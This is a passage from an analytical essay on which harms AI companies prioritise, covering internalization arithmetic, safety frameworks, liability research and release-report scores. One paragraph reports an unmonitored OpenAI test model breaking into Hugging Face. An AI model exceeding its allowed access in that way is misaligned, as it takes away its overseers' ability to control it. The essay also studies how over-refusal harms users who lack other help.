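Gebru and Torres also argue, without relying on history, that nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. An engineer can test a bridge because its purpose is known. They therefore want companies to build systems with a defined use. The people harmed by the missing tests will often be those the builders didn't think of.

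### What payment would leave out

Extending the earlier model shows how this view differs from the economic one. The internalization rate, r, can be low because the company avoids paying for a known harm or because nobody has connected the harm with its product. If m is the share of the harm that someone has measured and traced to the product, and q is the share of that measured harm that the company pays for, then r = mq.

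The second group in the example suffered a harm of 100 and had a rate of 4%. Suppose m is 10% and q is 40%. The table shows what happens if a government fixes one problem, the other or both.

| | Internalization rate | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.04 | 50 |
| The company pays for all measured harm | 0.1 | 31.6 |
| Someone measures all the harm | 0.4 | 15.8 |
| Both | 1 | 10 |

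Measurement helps more here only because m started lower than q. If the two figures were swapped, payment would help more. In either case, making the company pay for every provable harm still leaves about 16 units or more, compared with 10 if it also measured everything.

Critics predict that companies facing full liability would still miss some harms to people who have no say in what the companies measure. An economist would reply that full liability gives a company a reason to look for harm, but that reason depends on the company expecting someone else to find the harm eventually. The patients whom the health algorithm passed over had no way of knowing it, and the software looked accurate by the measure its makers had chosen.

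Valenzuela and Harding report that the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell reaches a related conclusion from inside technical safety research. Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang had proved that a system that pursues only some of the things a person cares about can eventually make that person much worse off, because it sacrifices the other things to get more of the ones it pursues. Hadfield-Menell then applied the proof to several people who each care about something different. It implies that anyone whose concern the system ignores ends up worse off, rather than just missing out on the benefits. The proof assumes that the concerns are independent of each other. Where people's interests overlap, as they did with good brakes, the people the system ignores may still be safe.

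Two experiments from the same workshop bear on whether giving people a say in a model's rules makes a difference. Researchers at Google DeepMind held focus groups with women, African Americans, Latinos and Southeast Asian Americans, and turned the discussions into rules for a model. These rules differed in important ways from those written by developers. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 people, chosen to represent the US population, to propose and vote on principles for a model. The model trained on the public's principles performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's and did slightly better on a standard test of social bias.

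That gain is modest, and the result only partly tests the critics' prediction, because the public helped write the rules but researchers chose the test. A more direct test would let the people at risk choose what to measure and check whether they found harms the company had missed.

### Ancestry and evidence

Where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is right. Researchers who measure racial bias use statistical methods that Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, helped invent, and that origin doesn't make their results any less valid.

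Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the label “TESCREAL” helps outsiders see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share, but it also covers people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay causes deaths. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, since anyone who believed that AI might end humanity within thirty years would make it a priority, whatever their philosophy.

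Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI don't hold these views. They argue that the ideologies still drive the race through the people who fund and lead it, and that the discriminatory attitudes are present now. This is a claim about living people, so evidence could support or refute it without tracing the ideologies' history. Max Tegmark and Geoffrey Hinton reply that extinction is the graver threat, and Silva and Oduro answer that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it. That is a good reason to let more people take part in the definition, but it doesn't show how likely extinction is.

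### Separate fields as a division of labour

Perhaps safety and ethics researchers have split the work. "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks," Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*. Albergotti agrees, and notes that the US workplace safety agency doesn't also handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. A broad definition could also draw work on bioweapons into political fights over diversity. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, object to the broad definition for a different reason. They compare current usage with safety science, the established study of accidents and hazards, and find that "safety" in AI has expanded to cover milder harms and different kinds of harm.

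Nelson disputes the history. She says that academics and companies' trust and safety teams used a broad definition of safety from the start, and that the British government's AI Safety Institute narrowed it in 2023.

The workplace comparison also supports the critics more than Albergotti acknowledges. The United States has a separate agency for workplace discrimination, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which can sue employers. Whether a similar division of labour inside an AI company is fair depends on how much money and authority each team has. It would be fair if the team responsible for discrimination had comparable powers, such as a threshold that could hold up a release, but under most frameworks that team has no such powers.

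Roytburg and Miller describe another worry, that calls for "justice" are too vague for engineers to act on. Some are, but the fault in the health algorithm was in what it predicted, and its maker could change that.

Critics disagree about whether to fight over the word "safety" at all. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, was wary of the US government's broad definition because it still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". Silva and Oduro also warn against reading their findings as an argument for absorbing research on race into safety on the field's existing terms.

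### Who speaks for marginalized groups

"Marginalized" covers people who want different things. A strict filter may protect Black users from abuse but also block those who write in African American English. At the Stanford workshop, audience members asked who had picked the four groups in Google DeepMind's study, and whether the white working class should have been one of them. Others worried that Anthropic's method could favour the majority because it kept only the principles that enough people agreed on.

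The critics' best answer is to be more specific. Silva and Oduro ask about Black communities, and observe that most research on race refers only to "racial or ethnic minorities" without saying which. Marie-Therese Png, a researcher at Oxford, told the workshop that companies should stop assuming everyone wants the same things from AI and let affected communities state their own goals, including communities that don't yet have access to the technology. Png admitted it is unclear who could speak for the many populations that now have no power. Participants in the discussion also warned that long consultations could delay justice for the people they were meant to help.

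## The catastrophic-risk view that the largest neglected group is everyone

The people most concerned about catastrophe think that the victims an AI company has the least reason to protect are everyone now alive and future people. Future people cannot take part in a company's consultations, however many it holds.

On this view, a catastrophe is the extreme case of a dispersed harm. Suppose a terrorist group uses a model to help make a virus that kills a million people. Most of the dead were never customers of the company that made the model, so they couldn't have put pressure on it by taking their business elsewhere. They can't sue, and most of them couldn't vote in the country that regulates the company. Before the attack, each person's share of the risk is too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

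Damages also stop adding deterrence once they exceed what a company is worth. If a company is worth $1 trillion and courts value each life at $10 million, it would owe everything it has after 100,000 deaths. A disaster that killed ten million people would be a hundred times as bad for the public but cost the company no more, so its internalization rate would be at most 1%. Executives could die in the disaster too, but self-interest leads them to count only a few of the millions of deaths.

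Everyone alive today can be neglected, even if no one is favored over anyone else, because the comparison is between harms. A company may protect a customer well against a faulty product and badly against a pandemic. People not yet born are a separate group, and none of them are customers.

### Future generations

Extinction would prevent future lives as well as kill everyone alive. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and their descendants might continue for a very long time. About 130 million people are born each year. If that rate held for a thousand years, extinction now would prevent 130 billion lives, about sixteen times the number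 of people alive today.

Many philosophers reject this step. They argue that nobody is harmed by never existing, so extinction is only as bad as the deaths and suffering it causes. But companies can also harm people who will be born anyway, for example by leaving them a world in which humans no longer control AI systems. Concern for future people therefore doesn't depend entirely on Parfit's argument, though the very large estimates of how many people are at stake do.

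Silva and Oduro quote two scientists who have ranked extinction above discrimination. In 2023, the news programme *Democracy Now!* asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He answered that extinction was "not something in the very distant future" and that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". *Rolling Stone* asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about the risks that Gebru had described in a paper on language models. Hinton said that the possibility of AI replacing people as the apex intelligence was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

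Tegmark's second point would apply equally to an asteroid, so it doesn't show how likely extinction is. Hinton's ranking doesn't settle how a company should divide its money. Someone could agree that extinction is the worse threat and still think a company's next million dollars would do more good if spent on reducing discrimination.

### How three companies choose their risks

The frontier safety frameworks put this concern into rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has unusually explicit criteria. OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability most closely only if the risk it creates passes five tests:

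1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools available in 2021.
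5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can prevent it after the event that sets it off.

Three kinds of capability pass: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

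Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, now version 3.4) sets no numerical threshold for severity. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, now version 3.1) is meant to address "severe risks" from highly capable models. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, lists the risks the framework covers.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
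|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems | Severe harm |
| Weapons | Biological and chemical | Biological and chemical, with separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear |
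| Other risks | Cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Sabotage by misaligned AI (systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend); automated research | Cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |

For novel weapons, Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19. OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions" of dollars is lower but still excludes almost any harm made up of small losses. If every person on earth lost $20 to an AI-written scam, the total would be about $165 billion, which is below that threshold.

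The biased health algorithm shows how the other criteria apply. Researchers traced how it caused harm and measured the bias, so it meets the first two. Whether it meets the third depends on how many patients died or became gravely ill for lack of care, which the study did not count. It probably fails the fourth, because Black patients were getting less care long before the software existed. It also looks weak on the fifth, since its maker could fix most of the problem. But the fix helped only later patients, and the harm to those already affected could still be permanent.

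### Harms that the frameworks leave out

None of the three frameworks lists discrimination, privacy violations or fake nude pictures among its main risks. Anthropic leaves concerns outside its framework to its research on societal impacts and its Usage Policy, a set of rules for customers. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) combined its rules against deceptive campaigns after the company found state media outlets and propaganda offices using its model to run networks of fake accounts. It also clarified requirements for uses in health and finance. These rules may protect many people, but they govern how customers use a model, whereas a framework bears on whether the company should release it.

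OpenAI treated persuasion as one of its main risk categories until April 2025. It said it dropped the category because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It also said it would keep banning political manipulation and investigating influence operations. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025), which has similar products, made the opposite decision and added a threshold for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm.

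OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, then brought the subject back by covering harmful manipulation. OpenAI's criteria for its main framework had not changed. This suggests that legal duties can widen what a company agrees to assess, although a document written for regulators doesn't show how much work goes into each risk.

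OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked risks to a list for further research. It reasoned that building a bomb requires scarce materials and that nobody can fully study the risk without classified information. Anthropic's weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons, though a threshold it added in March 2025 had also covered nuclear and radiological ones. A nuclear attack is about as severe as harms get, so severity alone doesn't explain which risks a company tracks. Its ability to measure a risk also matters, as critics say it does for discrimination.

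Like AI companies, the *International AI Safety Report* has narrowed its scope. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating other work, such as that of a new United Nations panel.

The two exceptions that Silva and Oduro name, NVIDIA and Cohere, show that other companies could have covered discrimination in their frameworks too. But the two aren't necessarily more concerned about marginalized groups. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, which can face lawsuits if they use a model to discriminate, so it may be responding to its customers.

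### Reasons for putting catastrophe first

OpenAI gives severity as its most direct reason for setting a high bar. It wanted the worst risks to get "attention commensurate with their magnitude", and it says its other safety work deals with lesser harms. A team that had to review every complaint about a chatbot might have little time left for bioweapon risks.

Irreversibility is a stronger reason. Companies can often learn from ordinary accidents. Microsoft improved its face software after researchers published its error rates, and later users benefited. But nobody would be left to fix a model that had helped to end humanity, and even if a company could fix one that had helped to cause a pandemic, millions of people might already have died. Companies therefore have to take precautions against such events before they have the evidence that would normally justify them.

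Defenders can add that AI companies know things about their models that nobody else does. Buolamwini could test face software from outside because it was already on sale. But when OpenAI found in August 2026 that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, few outsiders could have checked. If only the developer can test for a danger in time, it makes sense for the developer to concentrate on it. This argument also applies to some present harms. The patients whom the health algorithm passed over could not test it, and the researchers who did needed hospital records.

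Other laws already cover discrimination. An American employer who rejects applicants because of their race can face a lawsuit whether a manager or a model made the choice. But the employer is the obvious defendant, and an applicant who never learns about the model is unlikely to sue anyone. Existing law therefore justifies a division of labour only for the harms it addresses in practice.

### The arithmetic of a small chance

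People who prioritize catastrophic risks often compare harms by multiplying the number of deaths by their probability. A 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people amounts to 100 expected deaths a year. Spread across the world's population, that is about a 1-in-83-million risk per person each year, which helps explain why few people would act on it alone.

Now compare the disaster with a steady harm, such as a faulty medical model that kills 50 people every year.

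| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected deaths a year | Compared with the steady harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 times as large |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Twice as large |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | One-fifth as large |

The disaster ranks above the steady harm, but it would rank below it if it were ten times less likely. If the steady harm caused 300 deaths a year, it would rank above the disaster at the original probability, but below it if the disaster were ten times more likely.

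An estimate of the yearly chance of disaster can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The probability of ten years without a disaster is 99.9% if the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, and 99.99% if it is 1 in 100,000, so a decade without one gives almost no evidence about which estimate is right. Forecasters have to rely on tests of what models can do and on arguments about what people or models would do with those abilities, and both leave plenty of room for disagreement.

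With about 8.3 billion people alive, a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of human extinction equals 830,000 expected deaths a year. Even without counting future generations, extinction risk would outweigh a steady harm that kills 50 people a year unless the yearly chance of extinction fell below about 1 in 166 million. People who fear extinction see this as a strength, because the conclusion holds even if their estimate is very wrong. But it also makes the argument hard to challenge with evidence. Anyone who can describe a possible route to extinction could use the same method to dismiss every smaller harm, so the route has to be credible before the multiplication is worth doing.

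The totals also don't show where the next dollar should go. Suppose $10 million would reduce either the chance of the million-death disaster by a hundredth or the steady harm by a tenth. At the original odds, spending the money on preventing the disaster would avert one expected death a year, while spending it on the medical model would avert five. To defend spending on catastrophe, a company has to show both that the danger is large and that its precautions work.

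Uncertainty is no reason to treat the chance of catastrophe as zero, because a company that takes no precautions is also acting on an estimate. That estimate can be too low. In 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. The breach was far from a catastrophe, but it is evidence against trusting a developer's reassurances.

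### Whether catastrophe work suits the companies

Some precautions against catastrophe also benefit the company. OpenAI requires stronger security once a model reaches the High level, partly to stop thieves from taking its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These weights are a valuable trade secret. Research on making models follow instructions also produces something customers want. Bioweapons filters are better evidence of concern for the public, because they bring in few sales and can annoy legitimate biologists.

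Warning that a model has frightening abilities can also work as advertising, because it signals to investors that the model is powerful. But investors' reactions seem mixed. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to talk less about doom, while another found the company's warnings credible.

Delays are harder to explain as publicity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused one form of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The company said that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays", on top of the 20% computing overhead for monitoring. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco,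 2026) reports that in November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

These are real sacrifices, but self-interest could still explain part of the response. OpenAI acted after a break-in at a named company, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits or new regulation. Anthropic paused soon after filing to sell shares to the public, when a serious accident would have been especially expensive.

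### A focus on catastrophe and enough spending on it

A company that sincerely worries about catastrophe may still spend too little on preventing one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic first promised to pause development if it could not have adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026, it replaced that policy with one that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It admits that this had not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

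OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Both policies may be sensible for a single company in a race, but they make the public's protection depend partly on the least careful competitor, as the economic view predicts.

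Staffing is also in dispute. The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Critics look at catastrophe's share of the safety agenda, while those who fear catastrophe look at how much of the necessary protection is in place. Suppose adequate protection would cost 100 units for catastrophe and 10 for discrimination, and a company spends 8 and 2. Catastrophe gets four times as much money as discrimination, but only 8% of the amount required, compared with 20% for discrimination. Moving a unit from one to the other would leave the total shortfall unchanged at 100 units.

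## The market view that customers, reputation and existing law already do much of the work

Critics of the safety agenda and people who fear catastrophe both assume that AI companies do too little to protect others. Defenders of the market reply that new penalties would add little safety and might cost a lot if customers, reputation and existing law already push companies to be careful.

### How much safety lawsuits add

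The fullest version of this argument comes from research on ordinary products. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) concludes that for many widely sold products, the benefits of making manufacturers compensate customers injured by their products probably don't cover the costs. Legal expenses alone come to more than a dollar for every dollar a victim receives.

They mainly argue that lawsuits should be credited only with the safety they add to what customers and regulators already bring about. Sales can fall sharply when customers think a product is unsafe. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Odwalla's juice sales dropped by 90% after its products killed one person and made sixty others ill. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated on their own, although government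 researchers later concluded that the drivers were at fault. Volvo, by contrast, has been able to charge more because buyers trust its cars to be safe.

Polinsky and Shavell then looked at industries where liability had risen steeply. Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on injury claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but the rate of fatal accidents fell more slowly than it had before. Lawsuits over a childhood vaccine rose from about 2 a year to 217, but the vaccine did not change. John Graham, who studied American cars, found no measurable effect of liability on road deaths. He also examined five specific defects, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, and judged that other pressures would eventually have led to each improvement without lawsuits.

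*The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010) replied that customers often learn about a danger too late. Defective Firestone tyres probably killed several hundred people before the company recalled them. Reporters and regulators also learn about dangers partly through lawsuits, so abolishing lawsuits would weaken the other pressures on companies too. In interviews from 1983, executives at large firms indicated that liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, though it often gave them no clear direction.

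Their most damaging objection is that injured customers could sue a careless manufacturer throughout the periods studied. The studies measured the effect of moving from that rule to a stricter one, so they can't show how safe products would be if nobody could sue at all.

In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell told their critics that they had never proposed ending liability for all widely sold products. They also pointed out that the critics had cited no study finding that product liability reduced accidents.

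Both sides have a point, but the evidence transfers poorly to AI because it comes from aircraft, vaccines and cars, which all had powerful safety regulators. When Polinsky and Shavell wrote, the American road safety agency had a budget of more than $856 million, and the government's drug evaluation centre employed about 3,000 people. Extra lawsuits may add little to safety where officials already inspect the product, but could add more in an industry where officials have only begun to inspect it.

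### Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain

Tsoy, a researcher at INSAIT in Sofia, studies how market pressure works when one company makes a model and others build products with it. In Tsoy's example, competing travel agencies use the same language model to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses customers' trust or pays a fine, but the model's provider pays nothing directly.

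The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

Let n be the provider's safety training and k an agency's. The agency's cost for each sale is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

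Here a is the cost that training cannot remove, and b is the cost of accidents that training can reduce. The exponent β sets how quickly training reduces that accident cost. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general training data suits an agency's business less well than the agency's own data does.

The agency adds training until another unit would cost as much as it saves. That gives

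k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)) − n^ρ,

or zero if the result is negative. λ is the price of a unit of training, and A is how much profit the agency loses when its cost per sale rises. With β = 1 and n = 1, this becomes √(bA/λ) − 1, which has the same form as the spending rule in the two-group example.

Competition works through A. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. Much of the profit it gains this way is profit its rivals lose, but it counts only its own gain. Each agency therefore trains its chatbot more than would maximise the industry's total profit.

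That doesn't guarantee enough safety for everyone else. Tsoy also works out the safety level that maximises "market welfare", the sum of the companies' profits and the value customers get from their purchases. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to three cases, with β = 1 and the provider's training held fixed. Similarity runs from 0, for unrelated services, to 1, for identical ones.

| | Compared with the best level for industry profit | Compared with the best level for market welfare |
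|---|---|---|
| Two agencies, similarity 0.5 | 15% higher | 13% lower |
| Five agencies, similarity 0.5 | 53% higher | 3% lower |
| Five agencies, similarity 0.8 | 91% higher | 9% higher |

With only two agencies, safety always falls short of the best level for market welfare, however similar their services are. Adding competitors can also make each chatbot less safe. At a similarity of 0.5, going from two agencies to five lowers each chatbot's safety level by about 17%, because each agency sells less and so gains less from training. The gap between this level and the best level for market welfare narrows only because the best level falls even faster.

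The provider has a weaker incentive because a safer model saves every agency some training, but the provider recovers only part of that saving through its fees. If it charges by subscription, gets half of the surplus they bargain over, and ρ is 0.5, its safety level is a quarter of what would maximise industry profit while the agencies are still adding their own training. The agencies make up the difference, so the chatbots end up just as safe, but each agency pays separately for work the provider could have done once. They would all gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each bargains with it separately. If the agencies have stopped adding training, nobody makes up the provider's shortfall and the chatbots are less safe.

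Tsoy restricts the model to lower-impact errors that decrease steadily with more training data, and excludes catastrophes. Tsoy also assumes that the agencies are alike and that access to AI doesn't drive any of them out of business.

For third parties, the model's most important limit is that b counts only what accidents cost the companies. The main welfare measure leaves out direct harm to consumers, which Tsoy adds in an appendix, but the model has no bystanders. Harm to the woman in a fake nude picture would affect a company's choice only if fines or bad publicity raised b. If b is a quarter of what it would be for an equal harm to a customer, the formula with β = 1 gives half the safety level.

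Tsoy also finds that if a regulator moves some of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees and the level of safety stays the same. So safety doesn't depend on which company in the chain pays, as long as one of them does.

### Benefits that companies do not capture

Defenders of the market have a second argument, which does apply to third parties. AI companies are paid for only part of the good they do. If a free chatbot helps a farmer save a crop, the farmer and the people who eat the crop keep nearly all of the gain. Companies don't pay for all the harm they do, but charging them for all of it while they collect only a fraction of the benefits could make them give up useful work.

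Suppose a service is worth 100 to the public, earns its maker 10 and costs 5 to run, but does 30 of harm to strangers. Society is better off by 65. If the company has to pay for all the harm, it loses 25 and shuts the service down, and society loses the 65.

Stricter liability may have made small aircraft less safe. Polinsky and Shavell cite research by Randy Nelson and James Drews, who found that it raised the accident rate because fewer people bought new planes and more flew in older, more dangerous ones. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* argues that liability may also discourage innovation. Courts find new products harder to assess than familiar ones, and a new product may be safer overall while posing a new kind of risk. If courts are biased against new risks, companies have less reason to develop such products.

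But the argument depends on the harm being expensive to prevent. If spending 3 would cut the harm in the example from 30 to 1, a company that had to pay for the harm would take the precaution. Its costs would be 9, so it would keep the service open at a profit of 1, and society would gain 91. A company that never paid for the harm would have no financial reason to spend the 3. A government could also subsidise a valuable service and still charge the company for the damage the service does.

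Benefits that companies don't capture also give no reason to protect some victims less than others. They might justify charging companies half the cost of every harm, but that discount would apply equally to harms to customers and strangers. The people who benefit are often not the people who get hurt, and a woman whose colleague made a fake picture of her gains nothing from the farmer's crop.

### The cost of too much caution

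Companies can also hurt people by refusing to help them. Tsoy's model leaves this out because it is based on the assumption that extra safety training never makes an AI less useful. But a filter strict enough to stop most dangerous medical advice will probably stop some good advice too.

Suppose a filter blocks 10 dangerous answers that would each have done 5 units of harm, which prevents 50 units in total. It also refuses 1,000 harmless questions. Of the people who asked them, 900 call a doctor instead and lose 0.01 units each, or 9 in total. The other 100 have no doctor to call and lose 0.5 units each, or 50 in total. The filter therefore causes 59 units of harm to prevent 50, and about 85% of the harm it causes falls on the tenth of these people who have no doctor.

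This is a serious objection to the view that more refusals mean more protection. People with little money are the most likely to use a chatbot in place of a doctor, a lawyer or a tutor. A company that makes its model more cautious to protect vulnerable users may take away the only advice some of them can get.

It is less clear that the market prevents over-caution. Paying customers can switch to a model that refuses less, so companies have some reason to limit refusals. But a bad answer can lead to a lawsuit or a news story, while someone who got no answer usually has little to show a lawyer or a reporter. A company worried about its reputation could therefore protect a few visible victims through refusals that harm many dispersed ones, which would itself be a priority bias.

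### Customers who can leave and strangers who cannot

The market view is strongest for a customer such as a bank, which can test several coding agents, read its own error logs and switch to a competitor. Many AI users have less power than a bank. Polinsky and Shavell expect customers to react weakly when losses are small, rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace to a product, even if the product is widely sold.

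The market view is weakest for people who aren't customers, as Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge. A pizza parlour loses business if its pizza poisons customers, but probably not if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Many things affect an oil company's revenue, so the spill may still have reduced Exxon's sales, but the figures show no collapse like Tylenol's. Without liability, the price of pizza also leaves out the harm to pedestrians, so people buy too much of it from careless sellers. Like Trout, Polinsky and Shavell consider the case for liability stronger when the victims are strangers, so AI companies can't use their doubts about lawsuits by customers to excuse neglecting third parties.

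Existing law fills only part of this gap. By default, American law requires people to take reasonable care not to physically harm strangers. That duty would cover a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, but a woman shown in a fake nude picture has to rely on other laws.

### Evidence that reputation protects third parties

Reputation could still protect third parties indirectly. Some customers will leave a company that hurts other people, businesses may not want their names linked to it, and staff may quit. Many third parties are also customers, since more than a billion people use AI.

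Researchers could test this by comparing how many users or business contracts a company lost after equally well-publicised harms to customers and to strangers. If it typically lost 4% of its users after harm to customers and 1% after harm to strangers, the commercial penalty for harming strangers would be about a quarter as large. Researchers could also check whether business buyers pay more for an image model that refuses to make fake nude pictures. If they do, its maker has a financial reason to protect people who never use it.

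Companies sometimes change a product after bad publicity, as the makers of face-analysis software did. If no lawsuit or new law was likely, such a change would be good evidence that reputation mattered, especially if the company also protected similar victims whom no reporter had written about. If it helped only the person in the news, concern for its reputation would be protecting salient victims but not dispersed ones.

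## What research papers and release reports show about priorities

If AI companies avoid harm mainly to protect their reputations, they should test most carefully for the harms that would embarrass them. One way to check is to look at the reports that developers publish with new models. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) collected 186 of these reports and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each source from 0 to 3 on each of seven topics. A source scores 0 on a topic it leaves out, 1 for a vague remark that the developer checks for the problem, 2 for a concrete result, and 3 for enough detail for a reader to understand the result.

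### Reports published with new models

Developers' accounts of their own models averaged 0.77, while third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap comes from the method. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for each topic, so a study of bias had plenty of detail about bias, whereas a developer's report scored zero on every topic it skipped. Even so, the reports that companies published at release averaged only 0.56, below the score for a vague remark.

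The table averages the quarterly scores for release reports, with equal weight for each of the 186 models.

| Topic | Average score | Who mainly bears the harm or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.91 | Users and the groups that the content targets |
| Unequal performance | 0.72 | Users whom the model serves badly |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.70 | The groups that the model misrepresents |
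| Environmental costs | 0.66 | The general public |
| Financial costs | 0.54 | The developer and its customers |
| Privacy | 0.28 | People whose data the model learned |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.12 | Workers who label data and review disturbing content |

Sensitive content scores highest, and it is also the easiest of these harms to show in a screenshot. The next two topics often concern marginalized groups, yet they score well above privacy, which could affect almost anyone. The scores therefore fit a bias towards salient harms better than a general bias against marginalized people. The workers, whose conditions score lowest, are an important exception. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mention their conditions.

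Small differences in the table mean little, because some topics are easier to report on than others. Developers get some credit on environmental impact and financial costs just for describing their hardware, while researchers have few reliable ways to assess labour conditions or privacy.

Comparing companies gives a rough test of whether attention to catastrophe displaces attention to these harms. Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Z.ai, which still had no frontier safety framework in July 2026, averaged only 0.29, so a company can evidently neglect both kinds of harm. Google has a framework for catastrophic risks and also reports on social impacts in more detail than most. Anthropic's low score therefore doesn't by itself show that the critics are right.

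Reporting on bias and the environment has declined. The average score for bias fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then partly recovered to 1.09 in the third quarter. The average for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 to 0.27 over the same period, then to 0.18. The 2022 averages cover only four models and those for the third quarter of 2025 only 11, so one or two companies can change a quarter's average substantially.

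Comparing a company with its own past is more reliable. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its OPT model and its first two Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Technical difficulty can't easily explain why companies stopped reporting their environmental impact, since several had already worked out how to do it.

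### Ten developers on why they test

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025 to find out why the reports leave so much out. One interviewee at a for-profit developer said that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Another described the environment as "a touchy subject" and said that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. A third said that corporate customers worry about toxic output because it could damage their reputations, and that bias and unequal performance have less to do with reputation.

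This is some of the most direct evidence for the economic view, because people inside the organisations describe testing for harms that would hurt their employers. It also partly supports the market view, since customers' worries about toxic output seem to make developers test for it without a court order. But the same pressure does little to protect data workers whom customers never meet.

Politics can also discourage companies from attending to a group. One interviewee said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company downplayed it because of the political climate. Facebook's investigators were also worried about politics when they held back from proposing sanctions in India. The economic view can account for this if the internalization rate includes political consequences for the company, but those consequences may have little to do with how much harm the victims suffer.

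Ten interviews can't establish how common these motives are, and the researchers had trouble recruiting people outside Europe and North America. One interviewee also gave a less cynical reason for the pattern, pointing out that sensitive content is easier to define and measure than most of the other harms, so developers may test for it partly because they know how.

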